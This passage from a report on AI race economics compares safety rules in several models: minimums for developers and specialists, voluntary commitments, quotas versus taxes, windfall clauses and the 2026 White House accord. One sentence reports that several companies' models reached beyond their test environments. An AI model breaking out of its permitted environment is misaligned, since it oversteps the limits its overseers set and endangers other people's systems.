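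Without the rule, the developer would lose by doing this. The specialist would still add only 25 points, and the developer's half of the revenue would be $12.5 million. The rule guarantees the developer that someone else will do the work.

In this example, a minimum below 37.5 points changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing as before. A minimum between 37.5 and 50 lowers final safety to that minimum, and one above 50 raises it. A weak rule can therefore remove at most a quarter of the safety. The loss can be larger if the developer has a bigger share of the revenue. With an 80% share, a minimum of 31 points is enough to make it cut back, which lowers final safety to 31. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum for the specialist lowers safety.

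### Where to put the minimum

The next table applies the same formulas to other rules.

| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the specialist | Safety when the developer finishes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25 | 50 | $18.8 million | $18.8 million |
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 | $20.0 million | $4.0 million |
| 40 | None | 40 | 65 | $16.5 million | $26.3 million |
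| None | 100 | 29 | 100 | $41.4 million | $0 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | $25.0 million | $25.0 million |

A rule for the developer alone doesn't backfire in the model, because the specialist adds 25 points of safety to whatever it receives. But the developer pays for the improvement, and if its minimum is above about 68 points, it makes a loss and withdraws. This limits final safety to about 93 points.

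Setting a high minimum only for the specialist can bring the product to 100 points. The developer then does just enough to keep the specialist from dropping out, and takes all the profit.

With minimums of 50 and 100, both companies earn more than they did without a rule. A private agreement to meet these minimums wouldn't work because the specialist would break it. Once the developer has reached 50 points, the specialist earns $31.3 million by adding 25 more, but $25 million by adding the promised 50. The developer expects this, so it doesn't reach 50. The companies are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and the rule lets each rely on the other.

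Laufer and colleagues prove that both companies benefit even if the regulator sets the minimums only slightly above what the companies would have chosen anyway. In the example, minimums of 26 and 52 raise each company's profit to $19.2 million.

Regulating both companies isn't always enough. If the specialist's minimum is 40 and the developer's is 10, the developer still cuts back, and final safety falls to 40. A developer minimum of 12 prevents this, because cutting back then saves the developer too little.

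### How much a weak rule could matter

In the full model, companies also invest in performance. In a revised version of their paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak rule for specialists can backfire whenever both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without the rule. They also let the companies learn the rule and then bargain over how to split the revenue. In nearly 50,000 simulated games, some weak rules lowered safety under all three bargaining methods tested.

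A weak rule can do less harm when customers pay little for safety. If they paid only a tenth as much for it in the example, the product would have 5 points of safety without a rule, and a weak rule could remove at most 1.25. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about weak rules on ordinary product faults, which customers will pay to avoid, than about weak rules on loss of control.

Competition could also reduce the danger, though the proofs cover only one developer and one specialist, and Laufer and colleagues leave rivals to future work. In the example, the 40-point rule costs the specialist almost $15 million because the developer stops working on safety. If another developer still supplied 25 points on the same terms, the specialist would switch, and the threat of losing customers might keep the first developer working on safety.

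However, the model assumes that a specialist can replace every point of safety the developer leaves out. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer notes that a medical software company can't easily find weaknesses it inherited from the underlying model. He compares a rule for specialists alone to one that makes restaurants inspect their ingredients but places no requirements on suppliers. If the restaurants can't detect some kinds of contamination, careless suppliers do more harm than the inspection results suggest.

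Laufer says the model doesn't measure the effects of any existing law. The European Union's AI Act regulates both general-purpose developers and companies that build applications, so it doesn't apply to specialists alone. But the model suggests that regulators should check whether the requirements for general-purpose developers are strong enough to stop them from relying on everyone else.

Weak rules may also have political effects that the model omits. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, a 2026 essay, says weak rules might make stronger ones easier to pass, or might convince people that the existing rules are enough. The essay finds no clear evidence either way.

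### Developers that copy what pays

Even a rule that covers the right companies can do harm if the race doesn't need regulating. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a model of 100 developers that race in pairs. Some always take safety precautions, some never do, and others start by taking them and then copy their rival's last choice. Developers tend to imitate those that earn more, and occasionally one tries a strategy at random. The model shows which strategies become common when developers don't work out their best response.

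Four quantities determine the result:

- **The speed gained by skipping safety, *s*.** A careful developer moves at speed 1 and a careless one at speed *s*, which is 1.5 in the main examples.
- **The chance of disaster, *p*.** This is the chance that a developer that always skips safety loses everything it has earned.
- **The chance of being found out.** If others discover in any round that a developer is skipping safety, it earns nothing in that round.
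- **The length of the race.** A race is short if the final prize, spread over all the rounds, is worth far more than each round's sales. It is long if the sales are worth far more.

The experiments with people and language models used a version of this game.

### Short races

In a short race, almost all the money comes from the prize. Earnings in the model are per round, so a developer that finishes 1.5 times as fast earns 1.5 times as much from the same prize. The table uses a prize of 100 and leaves out the small income from sales.

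| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Both careless | Only one careless | What spreads | What pays the pair best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 for the careless one, 0 for the other | Carelessness | Both careless |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 for the careless one, 0 for the other | Carelessness | Both careful |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 for the careless one, 0 for the other | Care | Both careful |

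At 60%, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. This is the only one of the three cases in which they need a rule.

At 90%, developers are in an assurance game, and careful behavior spreads without regulation. If half of them are careful, a careful developer earns an average of 25 and a careless one about 11.

When the risk of disaster is 20%, two careless developers earn 60 each, even after allowing for disasters, while two careful ones earn 50 each. A rule that made both careful would therefore lower their earnings. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and warn against regulating it.

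The three regions meet at two boundaries:

- Joint care pays more than joint carelessness if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.
- Care spreads without a rule if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

When *s* is 1.5, the boundaries are 33% and 78%, and developers need a rule if the risk falls between those values. If five developers race instead of two, the upper boundary rises to 94%, because a group of five is more likely to include a careless developer that wins the prize. The lower boundary doesn't change.

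### Long races

In a long race, developers earn their money mainly from sales, and the prize hardly matters. In Han and colleagues' main example, the market is worth 4 per round and precautions cost a careful developer 1 per round. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% and the chance that a careless developer is found out is 60% in each round. By the paper's formulas, two careful developers earn 1 each per round and two careless ones earn 1.15 each. If only one is careless, it earns 0.86 and its careful rival earns 2.04, because customers who discover the carelessness all buy from the rival.

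Each developer therefore does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, even though the two would earn more if both were careless. This is a prisoner's dilemma with the usual roles of care and carelessness reversed. A rule demanding more care would be pointless here, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking instead. With these numbers, the two earn more by both being careless if the chance of disaster is below about 22%.

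One way to encourage risk-taking is to reduce monitoring. If nobody ever caught careless developers, carelessness would spread and each developer would earn 1.8 per round. Han and colleagues find that when a disaster is more likely, developers earn the most on average under an intermediate level of monitoring.

Regulators would thus need to know how long a race is as well as how dangerous it is. When the chance of disaster is 10%, regulation is unnecessary in a short race because developers already take the risk that benefits them most. In the long race above, with the same chance of disaster, they are more cautious than is best for them.

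### Sanctions and voluntary promises

A regulator that can't tell which kind of short race it faces might punish all carelessness. Suppose the penalty lowers a careless developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. The careless developer is now slower than a careful rival and loses the race, so more developers become careful. That helps when the chance of disaster is 60%, but at 20% it leaves each developer with 50 instead of 60.

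*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers that break a promise. Before a race, two developers can agree to take safety precautions, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer that accepts and then skips the precautions loses speed as a penalty, while one that refuses can skip them without being punished.

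The promise works because developers willing to sign don't stay careful when their rival refuses. At a 60% chance of disaster, a developer that refuses therefore earns only 30, while two that sign earn 50 each, minus the small cost of making the agreement, so signing spreads. At a 20% chance, two developers that refuse earn 60 each, so refusal spreads and nobody has to obey a harmful rule. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) maps the results for many speeds and levels of risk. Punishing broken promises greatly reduces carelessness where developers need a rule, without suppressing it where carelessness benefits them all.

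Either an outside institution or the other developer can punish a developer that breaks its promise. Punishment by the other developer works better if it slows the punisher less. For example, if it lowers the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, the punisher still wins. If it lowers the punisher's speed by a full unit, the punisher stops, and some cheaters survive in the population. Even then, promises make carelessness less common where developers need a rule.

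These promises are between two developers, and Han and colleagues leave agreements among larger groups to future work. If an agreement among five developers also required everyone's consent, a single refusal would release the other four from their promises. If the agreement instead took effect among those four, the fifth would be free to race ahead.

### A few influential developers

In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to race against and copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places up to about 1,000 developers in networks, where each competes with and copies only those it is linked to. If all have the same number of links, the results barely change. If a few have many links and most have only a few, care spreads among developers over a much wider range of risks in short races, though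 some races still need a rule.

The effect almost disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of links. This suggests that well-connected developers are influential because they take part in many races and earn more in total, so others copy them.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then require the best-connected developers in their model to always be careful. In a short race with a 50% chance of disaster, requiring this of a small minority makes many others careful too. With a 10% chance, most of the others keep taking risks, which benefits them most. A regulator that doesn't know how dangerous the race is could therefore do some good and little harm by regulating only the most influential companies.

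Targeting the best-connected developers is less selective in a long race. Forcing just the best-connected developer in 1,000 to be careful usually makes the whole population careful, even when everyone would benefit more from carelessness.

The results fit the wider AI industry better than the race at the frontier. Only a handful of companies compete at the frontier, and they already watch one another closely, so one careful company has no large population of developers to influence.

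### Whose losses count?

Han and colleagues measure social welfare by developers' average earnings. When they or Cimpeanu and colleagues say that a rule goes too far, they mean that it lowers developers' earnings overall. The model doesn't include losses to people who don't build AI, however bad the disaster.

The papers consider disasters that spread, but only to other developers in the race. In a short race, this spread changes neither boundary, because a careful developer with a careless rival has already lost the prize and has almost nothing more to lose from a disaster.

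Outsiders' losses change the result much more. Suppose the short race has a prize of 100 and a 20% chance of disaster, and outsiders also lose 900 in a disaster. Careless races finish 1.5 times as fast, so more of them happen in the same period. Over that period, two careless developers together earn 120, but outsiders lose an expected 270. Society has a net loss of 150, compared with a gain of 100 when both developers are careful.

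If a disaster costs outsiders *h* times the prize, carelessness is worthwhile for society only when *p* is below

(1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*).

With *s* at 1.5 and *h* at 9, this lowers the boundary from 33% to 3.3%. Outsiders can also benefit from AI, for example through new medicines, and a delay deprives them of those benefits. If they gain 900 from a success and lose 900 in a disaster, the boundary is about 18%. Whether a rule goes too far therefore depends heavily on benefits and harms outside the model.

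Even for developers, a disaster in the model has mild consequences. At worst, they earn nothing, and the survivors race again. If skipping safety tripled a developer's speed, it would be the better choice in the model whenever the chance of disaster was below 67%. That might make sense for a failed product, since companies can learn from one another's failures and try again, but it makes no sense for a disaster that nobody survives.

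The case for less monitoring in long races has the same weakness. When others find out that a product is unsafe, the model includes the developer's lost sales but not the harm customers avoid by not using it. This problem affects Laufer and colleagues' finding less, because they show that a weak rule can lower safety itself, however much society values it. But their model doesn't include disasters, only products that vary in safety.

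The regulators in both models are also unusually capable. Laufer and colleagues' regulator measures safety perfectly and punishes every violation. In the work on promises, an outside institution punishes cheaters without error, and the model leaves out the cost of enforcement. Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations for this role. Neither regulator has interests of its own, whereas a real one might choose a weak minimum because companies lobbied for it.

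Voluntary promises are also less attractive once harm to outsiders is counted. In the example where a disaster does outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, society is better off with careful developers whenever the chance of disaster is above 3.3%. But two developers that consider only their own earnings won't promise to be careful unless that chance is above 33%. Between those figures, both would refuse to promise, and only a rule that didn't depend on their consent would protect outsiders.

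## How can a regulator set rules without knowing what developers know?

Laufer and colleagues assume that a regulator can measure exactly how safe a product is. In practice, developers run most of the tests on their own models and see the results first. Outsiders disagree widely about the danger. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025) cites a survey of forecasts of extreme AI risk in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100.

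In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a technology is either safe or dangerous, and nobody knows which at the start. The developer sees everything the regulator sees, possibly earlier, and may see more. It is more willing to take risks than the regulator, for instance because other people would bear part of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how much risk the developer will accept, so it picks the rule whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

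### A free hand up to a quota

The answer is a quota. The developer pays nothing extra for making progress below the quota and may not go beyond it.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Development proceeds in steps that nobody can undo. If AI is safe, each step is worth 1 to society. If it is dangerous, *l* steps cause *l*²/5 of harm, so going from 10 steps to 20 raises the harm from 20 to 80. The regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that AI is safe. Its best choice is to stop after 10 steps, where the expected benefit is 8 and the expected harm is 4, for a net payoff of 4. The developer gets the same benefit but counts only a tenth of the harm, so it would stop only after 100 steps.

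A quota of 10 guarantees society 4, and no rule can guarantee more. The developer may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then even a regulator that chose the number of steps itself could do no better. If the developer takes all 10 steps, society gets what the regulator expected. If it stops sooner, it must have seen evidence bad enough to stop even a developer that counts only a tenth of the harm. The regulator would also have stopped if it had seen that evidence, so society does better than expected.

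The regulator doesn't need to ask the developer what it knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that asking can't improve the guarantee, because in the worst case the developer has nothing extra to report.

A fixed entry fee is useful only if the regulator wants revenue, because the fee doesn't affect when a developer stops once it has paid. But a regulator that wants revenue also sets a higher quota, since developers will pay more to go further. If the regulator in the example valued revenue as much as public benefit, it would raise the quota from 10 steps to about 18 and charge about 13. Society's payoff, excluding the fee, would fall from 4 to 1.3.

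### Why a steady tax can fail

The regulator could instead tax each step. A tax of 0.72 per step makes the developer stop at step 10, where the regulator wants, as long as both think AI has an 80% chance of being safe. But the developer may become more confident as it goes.

| Chance that AI is safe | Where the regulator would stop | Where the taxed developer would stop |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Step 10 | Step 10 |
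| 90% | Step 22 | Step 45 |
| 95% | Step 47 | Step 115 |

Suppose the developer learns nothing before step 10. After that, a dangerous AI may give a warning sign at any step, and the developer stops if it sees one. Each step without a warning makes the developer a little more confident that the AI is safe. If a dangerous AI would give warnings often enough, this confidence reaches 90% by step 45 and 95% by step 115, just enough for the developer to continue. A regulator with the same evidence would have stopped much earlier.

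In this example, a dangerous AI has a 79% chance of producing a warning by step 115, but the warnings come after the developer has gone too far. If development can't go beyond step 115, society's expected payoff under the tax is about −84, compared with 4 if the developer had learned nothing.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call this pattern "weak optimism" and think it is likely when harm is rare and extreme, because people then grow more confident during a long period without a disaster. Their result challenges the common argument that developers will keep AI safe by learning as they go. It also helps explain why researchers who worry about AI keep building it, though a race between developers would explain that just as well.

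The damage can depend on small differences in attitudes to risk. In an example from Koh and Sanguanmoo, the regulator has a risk aversion of 2 on a standard scale. Under weak optimism, as the technology grows more powerful, the regulator's expected payoff levels off at about −3 if the developer's risk aversion is 1.6, but falls without limit if it is 1.4.

### When does a limit beat a tax?

Economists have compared taxes with limits since Martin Weitzman's work in 1974. A tax fixes the price of an activity and lets its amount vary, while a limit fixes the amount. Which works better depends on how fast the harm grows as the activity increases.

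Suppose a company's next step is worth either 20 − *q* or 30 − *q* to it after *q* steps, and the regulator doesn't know which. If every step does 10 units of harm, a tax of 10 per step makes the company stop at 10 steps in the first case and 20 in the second, which is best for society in both cases. A limit of 15 steps would allow too many in the first case and too few in the second. Now suppose instead that the first 15 steps are harmless and the next one causes a catastrophe. A limit of 15 then allows every harmless step and prevents the catastrophe. A tax would have to be 15 per step to be safe, and the company would then stop after only 5 steps in the first case.

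Kaplow and Shavell (2002) object in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* that this case for limits assumes a fixed tax rate. A government could instead charge more for each further step as the expected harm rises. In the earlier example, the regulator could set the total tax after *l* steps at 0.036*l*², the expected harm that the developer ignores. This tax would work much like a quota, because even a developer that was certain AI was safe would stop at about step 14.

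Such a tax can even do better than the quota. If the developer comes to think AI has only a 50% chance of being safe, the regulator would want it to stop after two or three steps. The developer stops at about step 5 under the rising tax but goes to step 10 under the quota.

The disadvantage of the rising tax is that the regulator has to know how much harm the developer ignores. If the developer already takes all of the harm into account, the tax makes it count that harm twice. The developer then stops at about step 5 even with an 80% chance that AI is safe, and society's payoff is 3.1 instead of 4. A quota of 10 guarantees a payoff of 4 whatever the developer's preferences, so the case for a quota is strongest when the regulator knows little about both the developer's evidence and its motives.

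Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator that doesn't know whether the people who most want to do something harmful also cause the most harm. A ceiling again gives the best worst-case outcome. If the regulator knows whether people who want to do it more tend to cause more harm or less, a uniform tax can be best.

### Moving the quota

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator uses what it learns to adjust the quota, loosening it when it becomes more confident and tightening it when it becomes less so. In the example, if new evidence raises the regulator's confidence from 80% to 90%, the quota rises from 10 steps to 22. If confidence instead falls to 70%, the best stopping point is step 6, but a developer already at step 10 can't go back, so it must stop where it is.

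The regulator should also consider what it could learn from further development. Suppose a test at step 20 would show for certain whether AI is safe, and a safe AI could go on to step 115. Allowing development to reach step 20 carries a 20% chance of a harm of 80 and an 80% chance of a benefit of 115. The expected value is 76, compared with 4 from stopping at step 10. The regulator must still be ready to halt development if the test shows that the AI is unsafe.

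Drug trials work in a similar way. A company must get good results from testing a drug on a small group of people before it may test it on a larger one. Financial regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions have set up "sandboxes", in which companies try new products on a limited scale. But Koh and Sanguanmoo cite the legal scholar Hilary Allen's criticism that regulators became cheerleaders for the companies they had selected.

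This kind of promotion acts like a subsidy, which makes a developer less responsive to bad news. In the example, a developer that comes to think AI has only a 10% chance of being safe stops after about 3 steps. With a subsidy of 0.2 per step, it continues for about 8 steps. A rule that rewards progress up to the quota can have the same worst case as the plain quota, but in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model it never does better and sometimes does worse.

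The plain quota is also easier for a regulator to stick to. If a developer stops early, the regulator has no reason to offer it looser terms, since the developer has probably seen bad news. If a developer reaches the quota and asks for more, it may be only weakly optimistic. A real regulator under political pressure might give in anyway.

The quota can forgo large benefits when AI is safe. If the developer in the example could learn at the start whether AI is safe, and a safe AI could go to step 115, society's expected payoff would be 92 without a quota and 8 with a fixed quota of 10. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that a regulator that learns quickly can soon raise the quota. For one that learns slowly, they show that the rule that performs best on average also has a hard limit, if the regulator considers a wide enough range of possibilities. But that result doesn't show that the limit should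 be as low as it is under the rule with the best guarantee.

Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that AI regulators may have to pay for evidence, because development won't automatically produce it. In the example, paying for it would be well worthwhile.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Whether a regulator should wait for evidence depends on where the evidence comes from. Suppose an AI product has a 70% chance of being harmless and bringing a benefit of 10 a year, and a 30% chance of causing harm of 30 a year. Its expected benefit is −2 a year, so nobody should release it permanently without learning more. The table compares releasing it now with waiting a year, assuming a year is enough to find out whether it is harmless.

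| How people learn the truth | Can the product be withdrawn? | Expected benefit if released now | Expected benefit after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, with or without release | Yes | −2 in the first year, then 7 a year | 0 in the first year, then 7 a year |
| Only by using the product | Yes | −2 in the first year, then 7 a year | 0, because nobody learns anything |
| Only by using the product | No | −2 every year | 0, because nobody learns anything |

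The first row is close to the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023). In that model, society learns about the risks over time whether or not companies adopt the technology, and companies have no private evidence. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

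Companies that ignore part of the damage adopt too much AI. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but usually isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. In their model, the regulator knows as much as the companies do, so a tax is less risky than in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model.

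Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers the case in the second row, where people discover harms only by using AI. In that case, they learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. The argument for adopting AI faster is stronger if they can undo the adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess before release.

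Gans's argument is much weaker for a loss of control, because the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. But a small trial may be worthwhile even when nobody can withdraw the product. In the third row, releasing the product at a tenth of full scale has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first year. If it proves harmless, the company can expand it. If not, society is left with a tenth of the harm. The expected benefit is still 6.1 a year. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) likewise proposes that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the product. It rejects taxes alone because the regulator can't observe what developers expect.

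Another option is to make companies pay after harm occurs. Gans finds in a separate paper that this often works better than restrictions in advance. In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) design payments tied to public outcomes. These payments use companies' private information without requiring companies to reveal it. They suit ordinary harms, but no company could pay for a disaster that destroyed the whole industry.

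### Several developers under one quota

Koh and Sanguanmoo briefly consider several developers that differ in how much they would gain from safe AI, and therefore in how much risk they will take. A disaster hurts all of them, and its size depends only on how far the most advanced developer has gone. They all learn from the same evidence and see immediately when another stops. In every equilibrium, every developer goes as far as the one willing to take the most risk would go alone.

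In a version of the earlier example, suppose that each step towards a safe AI is worth 1 to developer A, 2 to developer B and 5 to developer C, and that each developer counts all of the harm. If there is an 80% chance that AI is safe, A alone would stop at step 10, B alone at step 20 and C alone at step 50. Together, all three go to step 50, where A's expected payoff is −60. If A stopped at step 10 while C continued, A would face the same danger with less of the benefit, and its expected payoff would be −92.

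A quota of 10 for everyone raises A's payoff to 4 and B's from −20 to 12 but lowers C's from 100 to 36, so C has a reason to oppose a rule that the other two want. If the regulator applies the quota only to C, B continues to step 20 and A follows.

Developers in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model win no prize for reaching a given step first. Adding one would probably make a quota harder to run, though this is an inference and not a result of the model. A quota limits how far developers go, but not how fast they get there. In Gan's model, developers that hurry have done less safety research by the time they reach each level of capability, so a quota that is safe at a careful pace might be too high for a race. A developer that privately saw bad news would also be less willing to stop short of the quota if its rivals were still advancing. But a lead would be worth less than in a race without a quota,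 because rivals could catch up once the leader reached the quota.

The prize also gives developers a reason to cheat. By Gan's formula, a developer that secretly gains six months on two equal rivals raises its chance of winning from 33% to about 44%. If the prize is worth three businesses, that increase is worth about a third of a business, before counting the added danger. If the regulator catches only one cheat in ten, the penalty needed to deter cheating would be more than three times the value of the cheat's business, which few companies could pay. Enforcing a quota in a race therefore depends more on finding hidden development than on setting large fines.

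## Which rules reduce the incentive to race?

Governments can slow a race by limiting how fast developers may go. They can also let developers set their own pace but change their incentives to rush. A rule might reduce the reward for coming first, make safety cheaper, or raise the chance of catching a developer that cuts back on safety.

The table compares some of these measures in Gan's model, where three developers compete for commercial leadership. Each measure applies to all three.

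| Measure | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed limit, with any length of delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Speed limit that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Winner gives away two thirds of the prize | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| 25% of compute must go to safety research | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
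| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | 61% | 17 months | 66% |

### Limits on speed

The speed limit that suits the developers best adds 51 months to the takeoff period. A government may be unable to hold development back for that long, especially if foreign rivals keep going. A limit that adds at most 12 months still provides about 40% of the benefit, because the first months of delay remove the most danger. The result is similar if the takeoff period would last 36 months at full speed, in which case a 12-month delay lowers the probability from 75% to 43%.

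A speed limit doesn't reduce developers' incentive to race. With research at 7.7%, each developer in Gan's model would still gain by secretly speeding up, so the regulator has to be able to detect violations.

The regulator also has to know how much compute goes to capability research. Developers could relabel some of this work as safety research, since an experiment that makes a model follow instructions better can make it both safer and more useful. It is probably easier to check the total compute behind a training run, or whether a company has kept to Amodei's proposed waiting period between models.

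### Sharing the prize

Developers have less reason to hurry if the winner can't keep the whole prize. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, under which AI companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the earlier example of two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, promising half the prize left a 10% risk of disaster. By the paper's formulas, promising 56% would remove the risk.

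The next table applies the formulas to the same two teams when each knows both teams' capabilities. Both promise to give away half the prize, but they may care more or less about the causes that receive it. Winning safely and keeping the whole prize is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0.

| How the teams regard a donation | Disaster risk | Expected payoff for each team |
|---|---|---|
| No windfall clause | 67% | 0.17 |
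| 20% as bad as a disaster | 45% | 0.36 |
| 60% as bad as a disaster | 54% | 0.21 |
| As bad as a disaster | 67% | 0.08 |

A rival that values what the leader will donate has less to gain by overtaking, so the leader can afford to be safer.

If the teams place no value on the donations, the clause does not improve safety. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning but risks destroying the prize, and the clause halves both the gain and the loss. The teams in this example benefit from the clause only if they consider a donation less than about 70% as bad as a disaster. Companies would therefore be more willing to sign, and would act more safely afterward, if they could help choose the causes that receive the donations.

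In Gan's model, the choice of causes is less important, because each developer also has a business that a disaster would destroy. If the winner gives two thirds of the prize to causes that no developer values, the prize's value falls from three businesses to one, and the disaster probability falls from 75% to 49%. That is almost as good as the 12-month speed limit, and it doesn't require measuring anyone's research. By the model's formulas, splitting half the prize equally among the three developers has the same effect, and splitting all of it would lower the probability to 12%.

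A company that refuses to sign a windfall clause keeps the whole prize if it wins, and still benefits from the others' caution. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. A team that considers a donation 20% as bad as a disaster then chooses between a payoff of 0.36 with the clause and 0.17 without it. But this rule lets one company block the clause for everyone. A tax on very large AI profits wouldn't need the companies' consent.

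Bova and colleagues find that companies rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. In the example, the leader would rather drop the clause only if its lead exceeded 0.9 out of a possible 1, which happens in 1% of races. But the winner has a much stronger reason to break its promise after the race, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that the winner may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

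Sharing profits also does little to weaken non-financial reasons for wanting to win. A company's promise to donate money barely weakens the motive of an executive who fears that an authoritarian state will build advanced AI first, or who wants to be remembered for curing a disease.

### Changing the cost of safety

Governments already influence the price of computing power, for example through taxes and subsidies. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how this price affects a race in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance. A higher price leaves them with less of both. When the developers are alike, it makes the race safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does.

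As a simplified example, suppose each developer has a fixed budget, and the odds of a disaster are proportional to performance divided by safety. The odds start out even, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The price of compute then doubles, so each developer can buy only half as much. If this cuts performance by 50% and safety by 30%, the chance of disaster falls to about 42%. If it cuts performance by 30% and safety by 50%, the chance rises to about 58%. A government that taxes compute to slow a race therefore needs to know whether the tax would reduce performance or safety more.

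Jensen and colleagues also consider a subsidy for a single developer. A large enough subsidy can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes, but smaller ones are less reliable. Subsidising a developer that considers safety much harder to achieve than its rivals do usually makes the race safer. Subsidising one that considers it only somewhat harder often makes the race more dangerous, possibly because a cautious developer tends to be behind and a modest subsidy makes the race closer. The government would also have trouble identifying which developer is much more cautious, because every applicant would claim to be.

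A government could instead pay for better safety research and give the results to everyone. In Gan's model, making this research 25% more productive would lower the disaster probability from 75% to 63% if developers didn't change their speed. But they increase capability research from 50% to 61% of compute, so the probability falls only to 66%. They go faster because a month of delay removes less danger when they know more about safety. For the larger improvements Gan tests, the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Better safety research is still worth having, and combining the 25% improvement with a speed limit would lower the probability to about 5%.

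### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

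- Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
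- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that the four layers might one day become law. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

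The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. A company can put all four layers in place and still gain as much as before by arriving early, so Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race. A voluntary promise to go slower wouldn't last in the model either.

Audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety research. Gan considers a strong version of this, in which every developer must raise safety research from 5% of its compute to 25%. In the model, this would lower the probability of disaster from 75% to about 46% if developers kept capability research at 50% of compute. Instead, they raise capability research to 75%, and the probability falls only to 53.6%. Adding a common speed limit to the requirement would lower the probability to 4.1%.

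Gan probably overstates how much developers would speed up. With 25% of compute on safety and 75% on capability research, they have none left to serve customers. The model leaves out income during the takeoff period, so this costs them nothing, but a real company would lose its revenue. Even on Gan's figures, the requirement achieves about three quarters as much as a 12-month speed limit. The accord, however, doesn't require companies to spend any particular amount on safety.

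### The case for the accord

Supporters of the accord think companies have good reasons to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued that trust and innovation don't conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned." Trump also told reporters that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation, according to *Tremendous Self-Regulation* (Mchunu, 2026). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

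Huang's argument fits some of the failures that led to the accord. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, and a business that might buy an AI agent would obviously care whether it will break into other companies' systems. The argument is weaker for a worldwide disaster, because a customer's choice of supplier barely affects the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests a better defence of the accord. If outside evaluators and regular meetings helped each company see how fast its rivals were moving, companies that feared a disaster might restrain themselves. Gan's model can't capture this benefit, because its developers never respond to one another. But the accord doesn't require companies to share their audit results, so rivals may learn nothing from them. Gan also notes that the meetings might raise antitrust concerns.

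Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

### Paying private regulators to look hard

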